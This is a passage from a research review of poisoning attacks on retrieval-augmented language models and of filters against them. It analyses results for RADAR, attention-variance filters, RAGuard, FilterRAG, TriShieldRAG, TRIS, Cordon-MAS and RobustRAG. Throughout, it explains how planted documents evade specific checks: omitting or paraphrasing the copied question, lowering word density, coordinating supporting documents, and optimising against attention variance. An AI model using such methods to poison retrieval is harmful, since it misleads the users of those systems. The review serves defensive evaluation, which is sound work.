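Chen and colleagues conclude that RADAR still works against text written to evade the NLI model. But they do not report how often RADAR kept the planted document, or how well the ambiguous answer worked without a defence. The attack may have failed because the answering model chose the correct half of the ambiguous answer, as Shen and colleagues observed, rather than because RADAR detected it. Reusing the attack makes the two filters easier to compare, but adds little evidence about other adaptive attacks, particularly ones aimed at the agreement scores that RADAR introduced.

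RADAR did about as well as ReliabilityRAG or better against static attacks. With ten documents and a false one at rank 1, both had 70% accuracy, and the ASR was 11% for RADAR and 14% for ReliabilityRAG. With 50 documents, RADAR's advantage in ASR was larger, at 7% compared with 19%.

RADAR also has a version for questions whose answers change over time. It adds the system's previous answer to the network as another node and updates its confidence in that answer as new documents arrive. If earlier support for the answer was p and support among the new documents is s, the updated confidence is ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − s)). For example, earlier support of 0.8 and new support of 0.3 give an updated confidence of about 0.63.

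Chen and colleagues tested this version on 500 questions whose answers change. With a false document at rank 1, RADAR was 63.6% accurate and had an ASR of 17.5%, compared with 53.9% and 27.5% for ReliabilityRAG, which received all the earlier documents as well as the new ones. The memory could also help an attacker, because a false answer that gets through once becomes evidence the next time someone asks the question.

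### Affirming the true answer first

The attack in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) seems well suited to avoiding contradictions, because its planted document presents the true answer as the established historical record and the false one as a later official correction. The attacker first asks the system six questions to learn which sources it treats as reliable, then refines the document privately and plants it once.

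Zhao and colleagues planted one document per question and fetched five, with Llama-3.1-8B answering 100 questions from each benchmark. They tried several defences, including InstructRAG, which has the model explain how the documents support an answer. The attack success rates were:

| Defence | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 40% |
| InstructRAG | 71% | 75% | 50% |
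| Paraphrasing the fetched documents | 63% | 77% | 39% |
| AstuteRAG | 30% | 46% | 21% |
| Answering from each document separately, as in RobustRAG | 43% | 39% | 20% |

Affirming the true answer seems to help the attack. On NQ, the full attack succeeded on 82% of questions, compared with 60% when the document described the correction without mentioning the true answer. When the document openly rejected the true answer, the attack succeeded on 73%, but the difference from the full attack could be due to chance. It is also uncertain whether questioning the system first helps. Without that step, the attack succeeded on 73% of questions on NQ, 77% on HotpotQA and 41% on MS-MARCO.

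None of these defences uses a contradiction graph, and Zhao and colleagues did not test ReliabilityRAG or RADAR, so InstructRAG's weak results do not show that the attack would get past either filter. There is reason to expect a contradiction check to detect it. The NLI model compares the answers that documents produce, not their full text, so mentioning the true answer in a document does not help the attacker evade the check if the model still gives the false one. During refinement, the attacker also revises drafts that make a test model hedge. This favours documents that produce a clear false answer, whereas the "A or B" attack favours ambiguous ones.

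The attack could still succeed when few genuine documents contain the answer, which the CorruptRAG team found common on NQ. If only one genuine document supports the correct answer, it ties with the planted one, and ReliabilityRAG keeps whichever ranks higher. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the planted document had an average rank of 1.42 on NQ, 1.00 on HotpotQA and 1.08 on MS-MARCO, so ReliabilityRAG would usually keep it. Preferring top-ranked documents makes sense if search engines keep attackers out of those positions, but these tests used a retriever that ranks documents only by how well they match the question.

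## Do filters based on attention, perplexity or wording hold up better?

Clustering filters and contradiction graphs check whether a document resembles or contradicts the others. Other filters flag a document as possibly poisoned if it strongly influences the answer, reads unnaturally, or repeats the words of the question.

### Measuring attention

As a language model writes an answer, it computes attention weights, which determine how much each new token (a word or part of a word) draws on each earlier one. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, use these weights to look for documents with an unusual influence on the answer. They reason that the model must rely heavily on one planted document for it to outweigh nine others. Attention should therefore concentrate on the words that state or imply the false answer, and clean documents rarely contain such words.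 In successful attacks on Mistral-7B with RealtimeQA, the most-attended token in a planted document received about five times as much attention as the most-attended token in a clean one.

The attention-variance filter averages attention weights over all the parts of the model that compute them. It then adds up the attention from the answer to each document and converts the totals to percentages. One version counts every token in a document. Two others count only the five or ten tokens that receive the most attention, so that a document does not score highly just because it is long.

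The filter then calculates the variance of these percentages. If the variance is above a threshold of 26.2, the filter deletes the document with the largest share and runs the model again on the rest. It stops when the variance falls to the threshold or when it has deleted as many documents as the operator assumes an attacker could plant. Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold one standard deviation above the average variance they measured with Llama 2 on clean RealtimeQA documents.

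With ten documents, the average share is 10%. Suppose m of them are planted and each receives x% of the attention, while the clean documents divide the rest equally. The variance is then

m(x − 10)² / (10 − m)

With one planted document, this reaches 26.2 when x is about 25, so the document can attract a quarter of all the attention before the filter acts. With five, each can attract about 15%, and together they can attract about three quarters. The limits are lower in practice because clean documents also differ from one another, but the calculation shows why the filter needs most of the documents to be clean.

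### Results against static attacks

Choudhary and colleagues usually planted one poisoned document among ten. On RealtimeQA with Llama 2, the version of their filter that counts every token cut the attack success rate of prompt injection from 88% to 5% and that of PoisonedRAG from 17% to 7%. Clean accuracy fell by 4% to 6% on average. With no attack, the filter removed at least one document from 9% to 36% of the document sets, depending on the model and benchmark.

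The test suited the filter because the attacker planted exactly one document and the filter could delete at most one. A much cruder rule, deleting the document that a reranker scored as most relevant, did about as well against PoisonedRAG. Over three models and three benchmarks, the ASR averaged 7.1% with this rule and 6.8% with the attention filter.

Length may also have helped the filter. The researchers repeated the false passage within each PoisonedRAG document, making these documents about twice as long as clean ones. In one test, the detector had to pick the poisoned set from a pair, so guessing would be right half the time. On NQ with Mistral-7B, it picked correctly for 54% of successful PoisonedRAG attacks when it counted five tokens per document and 79% when it counted all of them. Prompt injection documents were shorter than clean ones, and counting every token lowered the detector's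 accuracy on them from 79% to 48%.

### Attacking the attention filter

For their adaptive test, Choudhary and colleagues modified GCG and AutoDAN, two methods that repeatedly alter a text to make a model more likely to give a chosen response. They made each method minimise

L₁ + λL₂

where L₁ is low when the model is likely to give the false answer, L₂ is the variance that the filter measures, and λ sets the balance between them. Existing attacks have a low L₁ but a high L₂. Deleting the words that attract attention reduces L₂, but it raises L₁ because those words also make the document persuasive. The search therefore looks for replacements that keep both low.

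The attacker could read the model's parameters and the nine clean documents. The filter counted every token. Each test used 20 questions, chosen with a preference for those on which existing attacks had worked without a defence. The table gives accuracy followed by ASR:

| Model | Method | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | RealtimeQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | GCG | 55% / 15% | 35% / 30% | 15% / 10% |
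| Llama 2 | AutoDAN | 35% / 35% | 40% / 20% | 25% / 10% |
| Mistral-7B | GCG | 50% / 25% | 25% / 25% | 35% / 35% |
| Mistral-7B | AutoDAN | 50% / 20% | 20% / 15% | 30% / 25% |

The attack success rate averaged 22%. The highest rate was 35%, but this represents only seven successes in 20 questions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 18% to 57%.

The adaptive attack's ASR was about three times the 7% that ordinary PoisonedRAG averaged against the filter with the same models and benchmarks, but the choice of questions could explain much of the increase. On questions where PoisonedRAG had succeeded without a defence, the filter failed to delete its document about 19% of the time. Using the original documents on those questions might therefore have worked almost as well as optimising them for hours.

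The test may have used a weak attack, so 35% may not be the most an attacker can achieve. Unmodified CorruptRAG reached 39% against the same version of the filter, on RealtimeQA with Llama 2. The versions that count only five or ten tokens held CorruptRAG to 15% and 17%, but Choudhary and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack against them.

### Do cost and instability limit the threat?

Choudhary and colleagues describe their adaptive attack as an extreme case rather than a practical threat. It took an average of 1.7 to 5.2 hours per question, about a thousand times as long as PoisonedRAG. It also tailored each document to one question, one model and one set of clean documents.

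The running time would deter an attacker who wanted to target thousands of questions. It matters much less for a single valuable question, because the attacker does the work only once, before planting the document. The researchers also did not try to make the search efficient, so their times do not show how long a more efficient attack would take.

Their point about instability is stronger. An attacker can look up the current results of a web search but cannot stop them from changing, and an outsider may be unable to see a company's files. A document that balances attention among nine particular neighbours might stand out among nine others. Choudhary and colleagues did not measure this, but they could have done so by replacing some of the clean documents after the optimisation.

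An attacker could also avoid the effort of an adaptive attack by planting more documents. With four ordinary PoisonedRAG documents among ten, the ASR on multiple-choice RealtimeQA averaged 33% across models, close to the best adaptive result, even though the filter could delete up to four documents.

### Splitting a document to measure its perplexity

A perplexity filter does not need access to the answering model, but a simple one does little against PoisonedRAG. When Choudhary and colleagues deleted the document with the highest perplexity, the attack success rate on RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B was 25%, compared with 23% without a defence.

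RAGuard, which Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, introduced, looks for differences within each document. PoisonedRAG joins text that helps retrieval to a false passage, and the two parts may differ in fluency even if the document looks normal on average. RAGuard fetches 15 documents instead of five, splits each in two and measures the perplexity of both halves. It deletes a document if any of these is unusual:

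- the difference in perplexity between the halves, if it is very high or very low
- the higher of the two perplexities, if it is very high
- the document's similarity to the question, if it is very high

RAGuard decides which documents are unusual by comparing them with 1,000 random documents from the collection. It sets each cutoff so that 2.5% of the random documents lie beyond it. This makes sense for perplexity but not for similarity to the question. The 15 best matches among millions of documents will nearly all be more similar to the question than 97.5% of random ones, so the published rule should remove almost all of them. The false positive rate under PoisonedRAG was only 3% to 10% on the three main benchmarks, so the software probably sets the similarity cutoff differently.

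The results of testing the rules separately are also hard to reconcile. Any one rule is enough to delete a document, so adding a rule cannot reduce the number of deletions. Yet on NQ, the perplexity-difference and similarity rules together deleted 40% of clean documents, while all three rules deleted 3%. Either the partial versions used different settings or some of the figures are wrong.

Cheng and colleagues also focused on the white-box version of PoisonedRAG because it assumes a more knowledgeable attacker, but a perplexity filter can catch its text more easily than the black-box version's. In *CPA-RAG*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured an average perplexity of 488 for white-box PoisonedRAG documents, 63 for black-box ones and 49 for natural text.

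### Is rewriting an adaptive attack?

Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard against two attacks that they call adaptive. In one, GPT-4 rewrote the planted documents. In the other, people rewrote them to resemble clean text. The table gives the share of planted documents that RAGuard missed, followed by the system's accuracy:

| Planted documents | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PoisonedRAG | 3.8% / 99.9% | 7.6% / 97.3% | 5.9% / 98.8% |
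| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 4.8% / 98.2% | 6.7% / 97.4% | 6.2% / 97.8% |
| Rewritten by people | 1.7% / 99.6% | 0.8% / 99.9% | 2.3% / 99.0% |

RAGuard caught the documents rewritten by GPT-4 about as often as the originals, and it caught those rewritten by humans more often. An attacker who knew the filter's scores would have no reason to plant a rewrite that was easier to detect than the original, so the human rewriters were probably trying to make the text look natural to a reader. That does not necessarily change what RAGuard measures.

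GPT-4 was instructed only to write text that would make other models give the wanted answer, much as in the original PoisonedRAG. The instruction didn't mention perplexity or similarity to the question. Neither test is an adaptive attack in the strict sense, because nobody used the filter's measurements to write or select the documents. The tests show that RAGuard can handle some changes of wording, but they don't show how it would do against an attacker who tailors documents to its scores.

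A stricter test would be easy to run because RAGuard measures perplexity with GPT-2 and similarity with Contriever, which are both publicly available, and an attacker could estimate the cutoffs from ordinary text. An evaluator could score many drafts of a poisoned document, keep those that pass all three rules, and measure how often the retriever fetches them and the model gives the false answer.

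### Counting words from the question and answer

In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues expect a PoisonedRAG document to be full of words related to both the question and the false answer.

Their filter, FilterRAG, gives each document and the question to a small language model, which writes an answer. The filter then looks for words in the document that are close in meaning to words in the question or that answer. It calculates

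density = occurrences of matching words / number of different words in the document

and keeps the document only if the density is below 0.2. Suppose a planted document has 40 different words and matching words occur 12 times. Its density is 0.30, so the filter deletes it. A clean document with 80 different words and ten matches has a density of 0.125 and survives.

A second version, ML-FilterRAG, adds three measurements, including perplexity and the small model's confidence in its answer. It replaces the single threshold with a classifier trained on labelled examples of clean and planted documents.

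With GPT-4 answering, FilterRAG cut PoisonedRAG's ASR from 90% to 9% on HotpotQA, from 82% to 9% on MS-MARCO and from 87% to 3% on NQ. This was close to the best possible result, because the attacker's answer appeared in 9%, 5% and 2% of replies even with no planted documents. But each test gave the filter two planted documents and two clean ones, and the model then read two of the documents the filter kept. There were always enough clean documents to replace the planted ones, which is not true when planted documents fill the whole top five.

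Edemacu and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG, as they acknowledge, and did not test an adaptive attack. They found that synonyms could evade the filter if it counted only exact matches. On MS-MARCO, exact matching left 42% of the final documents poisoned, compared with 6.5% when the filter also counted words of similar meaning.

Their threshold tests suggest how much an attacker might gain by lowering the density. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the poisoned share of the final documents from 6.5% to 23%, and raising it to 0.4 increased it to 54%. An attacker who cut each poisoned document's density by 0.1 or 0.2 should get at least as many past the original 0.2 threshold as these higher thresholds let through. The attacker could do this by making the documents longer, since density depends on how many different words a document contains. The extra text might also make the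 documents harder to retrieve or less persuasive, so a proper test would have to measure whether the whole attack succeeds.

### Looking for a copy of the question

In the CamoDocs paper, Jung and colleagues tested a simpler filter that checks whether a document contains text similar to the question. It slides a window along the document and compares each stretch with the question by their longest shared sequence, much as ROUGE-L does. If the similarity is above 0.8, it deletes the document.

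This kept PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and prompt injection below 12% ASR on all three benchmarks with all three open models. Clean documents rarely repeat a whole question, so the filter had little effect on clean accuracy.

CamoDocs, which does not copy the question, still succeeded on 75% to 78% of HotpotQA questions with the open models. It succeeded less often on NQ (39% to 40%) and MS-MARCO (26% to 28%).

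Jung and colleagues also adapted the older attacks by replacing the copied question with a paraphrase. They tested these attacks on HotpotQA against a stronger detector, in which a language model looks for the question or a close paraphrase. The adapted attacks succeeded on only 6% to 8% of questions, but CamoDocs still succeeded on 73%. Recognising paraphrases therefore helps against attacks that reword the question, but not against documents that never restate it.

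### Fluent documents without repeated wording

CPA-RAG tries to evade several surface checks at once. It has several language models write and rewrite each document, and keeps only versions that closely match the question and make a test model give the false answer. Repeated rewriting makes the text more fluent and varied. The documents had an average perplexity of 43, slightly below that of natural text, and each took about 20 seconds to prepare.

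Li and colleagues report that CPA-RAG had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92% against a perplexity filter, while white-box PoisonedRAG fell below 10%. Removing similar texts lowered CPA-RAG's ASR by 6.5%, compared with 19.2% for PoisonedRAG. When they combined the perplexity and duplicate filters with paraphrasing of the documents, CPA-RAG's ASR was 14.5 percentage points higher than that of existing black-box attacks. Combining checks adds little protection if the same rewriting gets a document past all of them.

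CPA-RAG is only partly adaptive, because it aims for natural text in general and does not use any filter's score to choose documents. It keeps a document only if the document's embedding is at least as close to the question's embedding as the embedding of a version with the question copied in. A filter that deletes unusually close matches, as RAGuard does, might therefore catch many of these documents, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

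### Traits that an attack needs

Some of the traits that filters detect are necessary to an attack, while others can be removed without weakening it. An evaluator can find out whether a trait is necessary by running the attack with and without it, in a system that does not check for that trait.

Jung and colleagues' results allow this comparison for the copied question. They tested CamoDocs with and without a copy against Isolation Forest, a general method for finding outliers that does not look for the question's wording. With Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR was:

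| Benchmark | With the question copied in | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| NQ | 71.3% | 41.7% |
| MS-MARCO | 69.8% | 24.5% |

Leaving out the copy of the question did not lower the ASR on HotpotQA, but it lowered the ASR by almost two thirds on MS-MARCO. A filter that looks for the question can therefore be useful on one collection even when attackers evade it completely on another.

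A planted document can work without high perplexity, as CPA-RAG shows. It needs some words related to the question and the answer, but not at the density FilterRAG looks for.

A trait that every successful attack must have is useful to a filter only if clean documents usually lack it. Every planted document must be similar enough to the question for the retriever to fetch it, but so must every clean document in the top k. A successful attack must also influence the answer, but a clean document that contains the correct answer should do so too. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that when very few clean documents contain the answer, those documents may attract the most attention and their filter may delete them.

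Attention is also only an indirect measure of a document's influence, and Choudhary and colleagues do not claim that it shows what caused an answer. An attacker may be able to reduce the attention a document receives without making it less persuasive. Choudhary and colleagues also leave open whether some attacks could make a document's influence too hard to compute, even though evidence of it exists.

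## Does combining several checks help?

A poisoned document that passes one filter may fail another, so some defences combine checks that look for different traits. If three checks each miss 20% of poisoned documents and err independently, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of them will pass all three. Cheng and colleagues multiply miss rates this way in a theorem about RAGuard's three rules.

Multiplying the pass rates is valid only if passing one check makes a document no more likely to pass the others. RAGuard's two perplexity rules use the same pair of measurements, so a document with two fluent halves will usually pass both. In the worst case, the same 20% of documents pass every check, and the combination is no better than a single check. An adaptive attacker may get more than 20% through, because that figure is for documents that weren't written to pass the checks.

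### Three checks in sequence

Mohanty and colleagues built TriShieldRAG so that an attacker would have to pass three different checks, then reported that it failed against an adaptive attack.

The first check examines each document by itself and gives it two scores. One score rises when the document repeats words. The other increases by 0.5 if the document contains the exact question, 0.4 if it is short and contains a question-like sentence, and 0.3 if it uses stock phrases that claim authority. The check removes a document if either score reaches 0.5. The design also includes a test for unusual embeddings, but this test had no effect because the software never calculated the average embedding it needs.

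The second check gives each remaining document a trust score:

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × agreement + 0.20 × relevance

The source score is 1 for approved sources, 0.5 for unknown ones and 0.1 for untrusted ones. Agreement is the share of the document's words that also appear in the other fetched documents. Relevance is the retriever's score, which gets the least weight because the attacker has the most control over it. The check drops documents that score below 0.35 and sorts the rest by trust.

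The third check gives the remaining documents to three models from different companies: Claude, Mistral Small and a small version of Llama 3.2. If at least two agree, the system accepts their answer. Otherwise it discards the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and holds a final vote. Each question therefore takes three to six model calls instead of one.

The tests used 100 questions from each collection, with five planted documents per question and k = 5. For NQ, the retriever searched the full collection. The static attack was PoisonedRAG. The adaptive attack changed only the formatting, leaving out the copied question and using ordinary titles. These are the attack success rates, averaged over four runs on NQ and three on HotpotQA:

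| Collection | Defence | ASR, static attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | None | 79% | 56% |
| | Perplexity and duplicate filters | 77% | 56% |
| | TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | None | 89% | 86% |
| | Perplexity and duplicate filters | 85% | 85% |
| | TriShieldRAG | 10% | 85% |

### One rule did nearly all the work

Under the static attack, every planted document scored exactly 0.5 on the first check, only because it contained the question. The check would have missed all of them if it had required a score above 0.5 instead of at least 0.5. Without the copied question, the pattern score fell to zero and the repetition score was between 0.10 and 0.31. All 500 planted documents then passed on NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The attacker needed only a description of the check, without any optimisation or access to the retriever.

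The first check blocked poisoned documents on 99 of the 100 NQ questions, leaving the other two almost nothing to catch. The attack's 1% success rate is therefore little evidence of how well those two checks work.

### When agreement favours the attacker

The second check favours documents that agree with one another, because genuine documents on the same subject should. But planted documents also share a lot of vocabulary. Mohanty and colleagues first reasoned that the check would favour planted documents only once they made up more than half of the fetched documents.

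The test used sets of five documents with different numbers of poisoned ones, and compared the average agreement scores of the poisoned and clean documents. Poisoned documents began to score higher than clean ones at a poison fraction of 0.214 on NQ, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS-MARCO. Separate estimates from two halves of the NQ questions were 0.209 and 0.219, so the NQ figure is fairly stable.

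With five documents, the poison fraction can change only in steps of 0.2. In practice, the attacker gains the advantage with two poisoned documents on NQ and HotpotQA, and with three on MS-MARCO. The original reasoning was therefore right only for MS-MARCO.

The researchers also tried to predict the threshold from how much wording the documents share. They proposed

threshold = clean overlap / (poisoned overlap + clean overlap)

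and predicted, before measuring it, that MS-MARCO's threshold would be below 0.214. It turned out to be more than twice that, and they dropped the formula. They had expected MS-MARCO's web passages to be the most varied of the three collections, but the passages contain so much stock wording that they were the most alike. Clean agreement alone does not predict the threshold either, because it is lower on HotpotQA than on NQ while the threshold is higher. An operator would have to measure the threshold for each collection, using the kind of poisoned documents an attacker might plant.

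On NQ, the average scores were:

| Poisoned documents among five | Agreement, poisoned | Agreement, clean | Trust, poisoned | Trust, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.534 | 0.388 | 0.555 |
| 2 | 0.633 | 0.501 | 0.426 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.660 | 0.435 | 0.436 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.673 | 0.333 | 0.441 | 0.493 |

Clean documents kept the higher average trust even when the planted documents scored higher on agreement, but only because the experiment labelled the planted ones as poisoned. That label gave them a source score of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which lowered their trust by 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a defender who could label planted documents correctly would have little need for the defence. Without the 0.18 reduction, planted documents would have had the higher average trust on NQ and HotpotQA even when only one of the five documents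 was planted.

Even with the label, the average poisoned document scored above the 0.35 cutoff, so the second check probably removed few of them and mainly changed the order in which the models read the documents.

### Three models reading the same documents

The vote should help if the models make different mistakes, which is why the researchers chose models from different companies. But all three read the same documents. In another test on NQ, the researchers varied the number of poisoned documents and ran the full system with the adaptive attack. Agreement in this table means the average share of the vote that went to the winning answer:

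| Poisoned documents among five | ASR | Agreement among models | Questions on which the system discarded a clean document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agreed most when all five documents were poisoned, and their answers were then almost always wrong. Agreement fell as the ASR rose from 2% to 81%, then jumped once no clean documents were left, so Mohanty and colleagues overstate the pattern when they describe agreement as anti-correlated with correctness. Agreement was high at both ends because it reflects whether the documents are consistent, and five false documents can be as consistent as five true ones. A system therefore can't use agreement of 0.95 to distinguish the two cases. Answering from each document separately, as RobustRAG does, would remove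 this particular link between the models' errors.

The researchers attribute part of the failure to the second retrieval, which they say discards the clean document because it has the lowest trust. Their own figures do not support this for sets with three or more poisoned documents, where the system never discarded a clean one. It discarded clean documents most often when there was no attack, because the models worded the same answer differently and the system wrongly counted this as disagreement.

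The vote itself may have done more harm. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out that the documents conflicted, but the two smaller models outvoted it. Giving more weight to trusted answers sent these cases to a second vote, but this reportedly did not change the outcome.

### Is the defence worse than none?

On NQ, the adaptive attack succeeded 62.0 ± 0.8% of the time with TriShieldRAG and 55.5 ± 2.5% without it. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the defence is actively harmful on this collection. The ± figures are standard deviations across four runs on the same 100 questions, so they reflect the randomness of the models' answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

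For a success rate p measured on n questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is about √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.62 and n = 100, this is 4.9 percentage points. If the two rates came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would be about 7 points, slightly more than the difference itself.

Both systems answered the same questions, however, so a paired comparison is more precise. In the published per-question results, adding the defence made the attack succeed more often on just over 20 questions, less often on seven and equally often on the rest. The average increase is 6.5 points with a standard error of about 3.4, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 13 points. The uneven split between questions looks like stronger evidence, since it would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, but nearly half of the questions where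 the defence did worse differed by a single run out of four.

The same comparison on HotpotQA shows no sign of harm. The defence did worse on six questions and better on seven, so the ASR fell by an average of one point, with a standard error of about three. Averaged across the two collections, the ASR was about three points higher with the defence, with an interval from about −2 to 7. These results are much stronger evidence that the defence gave no useful protection against this attack than that it made things worse.

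The undefended system also used only one model, while TriShieldRAG used three, two of which were small. If the single model was harder to mislead than the three together, voting could raise the ASR even without the other checks. Running the same three-model vote on unfiltered documents would separate the effect of voting from that of the other checks.

An attacker would use the stronger static attack against an undefended system, so TriShieldRAG lowers the attacker's best result on NQ from 79% to 62%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a 17-point drop. On HotpotQA, where the copied question matters less, the best result falls only from 89% to 85%.

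The first check probably causes this reduction, because it forces the attacker to leave out the copied question. If an operator ran only that check and it removed no clean documents, the adaptive attack on NQ should succeed about 56% of the time, as it does without a defence. The other two checks would then add as many as five model calls per question without measurably improving protection.

An overall ASR can also hide individual questions on which a defence does harm. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without an attack, and with and without a defence. On HotpotQA and NQ, they found that existing defences prevented some attacks but could also introduce the attacker's answer where it had not appeared without the defence. The ranking of the defences could change with the definition of a successful attack, for example if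 the model had to endorse the false answer, not just mention it.

### Better results against weaker tests

Several other layered defences have much lower reported attack success rates, but their tests are not equally demanding. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the earlier filter of the same name, first trains the retriever to rank poisoned documents lower. A second layer then removes each fetched document in turn, generates a new answer, and checks whether the answer changes or the model becomes more certain. The final answer leaves out the document with the highest combined score on these two checks.

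This reduced the ASR to zero in every defended test on NQ. But the researchers wrote the poisoned documents themselves, using the same three types of false text they had trained the retriever on. The attack was also weak, since it never succeeded against an ordinary, undefended keyword search with up to 20% of the documents poisoned. Kumar and colleagues name PoisonedRAG as an important next test.

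Removing one document at a time should work best against a single planted document. If four documents support the same false answer, removing one leaves three, so the answer may not change. Removing the only clean document could even make the model more certain, in which case the filter might delete the correct evidence.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) includes a separate adaptive attack for each of the defense's three layers. The defended system answers questions about building regulations from a graph of linked facts. None of the adaptive attacks did better than the ordinary attack, and one could produce poison for only 32 of the 72 targets.

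A second test shows how easily an evaluator could misread a successful attack. With only the last layer switched on, the attack aimed at that layer got 17 of 213 records through, compared with 5 for the ordinary attack. But an attack aimed at a layer that was switched off got 18 through, so the increase from 5 to 17 isn't evidence that the attack worked by evading the last layer. The results also don't show that the layer would withstand a more effective attack aimed at it.

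### Planted documents that support one another

*Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) prevents the model that writes the answer from reading the retrieved documents. One model extracts short factual claims from the documents, a second compares the claims, and a third checks whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. If they are, another model writes the answer from them.

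The researchers chose this design because spotting a conflict did not stop a model from repeating a false claim. When they told an ordinary system to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information, the attack success rate fell only from 34% to 24%. In some of the failures, the model noticed the contradiction while reasoning but still gave the attacker's answer.

The model that compares the claims gives each one a risk score:

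risk = influence × (1 − support)

Influence measures how much the answer changes without the claim, and support is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. The system rejects claims with a risk above 0.65. A lone false claim with an influence of 0.8 and no support has a risk of 0.8, so it is rejected. If half of the related claims support it, the risk falls to 0.4 and it passes. Planting documents that agree with the claim therefore lowers its risk by raising support, and should lower it further by reducing influence, because removing one of several matching claims changes the answer less.

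The average ASR over five collections fell from 27.5% to 2.1% against the ordinary attack, which planted one document per question. When the attacker planted documents that supported one another, 70.3% of the attacks passed the comparison between documents and 63.3% got through the whole system. Yu and colleagues conclude that comparing documents cannot distinguish coordinated false claims from genuine agreement when the attacker controls enough of them.

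Adding a check against the model's own knowledge cut this attack's success rate from 46.9% to 26.5% on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. This check uses information that the attacker cannot change by planting more documents. Even without an attack, the system refused to answer about 40% of questions.

### A third check that did help

Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, report the best results for a layered filter against an attacker who knows its general design. Their system fetches 50 documents. The first layer clusters them using a different embedding model from the retriever's and keeps the largest group. The second looks for a copy of the question at the start of each document. In the third, a language model answers the question from memory, then judges each document separately and removes any that strongly contradict its answer.

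The first two layers alone cut the static attack's success rate from 67% to 3% on NQ, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. The adaptive attacker reworded the copied question to evade the second layer, and nearly all the planted documents still reached the top 50. On 100 NQ questions, this attack succeeded 45% of the time without a defence, 32% with two layers and 15% with all three. Unlike TriShieldRAG's later checks, the third layer clearly made up for some of the protection lost to the rewording.

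A harsher test placed the poisoned documents at the top of the model's prompt, so the attacker did not have to compete for rank. These are the success rates on 30 NQ questions:

| Attack | No defence | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Varied false passages | 67% | 10% | 10% |
| Reworded question | 67% | 57% | 40% |
| Both changes | 70% | 50% | 33% |

Rates near the middle of the range have a standard error of about nine points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But rewording the question clearly defeated the second layer here as well, and the third recovered only part of the loss.

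Using a second embedding model does not seem to explain the better results. When Munir and colleagues clustered with the retriever's own model, the ASR on NQ was 33%, almost the same as with the second model. Fetching more documents probably matters more. Five planted documents are only a tenth of the 50 fetched, so the largest group is usually clean. The third layer also checks documents one at a time, so a false claim cannot outweigh the evidence against it just by appearing in several documents.

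With five retrieved documents (k = 5), the attack success rate rose to between 85% and 93%. The researchers attribute this to having too few documents to cluster. Another likely reason is that the system passes on the original set if its checks reject every document. Five planted documents that copy the question could fill the whole set, fail the second layer and still reach the model.

The third layer also added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Under the static attack, it raised the ASR from 3% to 9% on NQ and from 12% to 31% on HotpotQA. Munir and colleagues explain that it sometimes removes clean documents that differ from what the model learned in training. In a comparison on 30 NQ questions, their full system did no better than TrustRAG with its self-check, with an ASR of 33% compared with 30%.

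The adaptive attacker did not know the second embedding model or the thresholds. An attacker who knew them could reword the question and also try to write documents that join the largest group and avoid a strong contradiction. The third layer can also do little when the model has no relevant knowledge. On ten questions about events after the model's training, this layer made no judgement and kept every document that reached it. The system would then have to rely on its first two layers, which left an ASR of 32% on NQ once the attacker reworded the question.

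## Do mathematical guarantees make adaptive testing unnecessary?

A filter that has survived many attacks may still fail against the next one. A robustness certificate is meant to rule this out by proving that a defence holds against every attack within stated limits, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The limits usually cap how many of the retrieved documents are planted, but the attacker can write anything in them and know exactly how the defence works.

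### Answering from each document separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defence of this kind for RAG. In an ordinary system, all the documents share one prompt, so a single planted document can change how the model treats the rest. RobustRAG has the model answer from each document separately, so one planted document can corrupt only one answer. It then combines the answers in a way that limits each one's influence.

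With multiple-choice questions, a vote among the documents can be enough to guarantee the answer. Suppose the system fetches ten documents and the attacker can plant one. The planted document pushes out the lowest-ranked clean one, leaving nine clean documents. If seven of those lead to answer A and two to answer B, the attacker can raise B's total only to three, so A wins whatever the planted document contains. In general, the winner is safe if its lead among the clean documents is larger than the number of planted ones.

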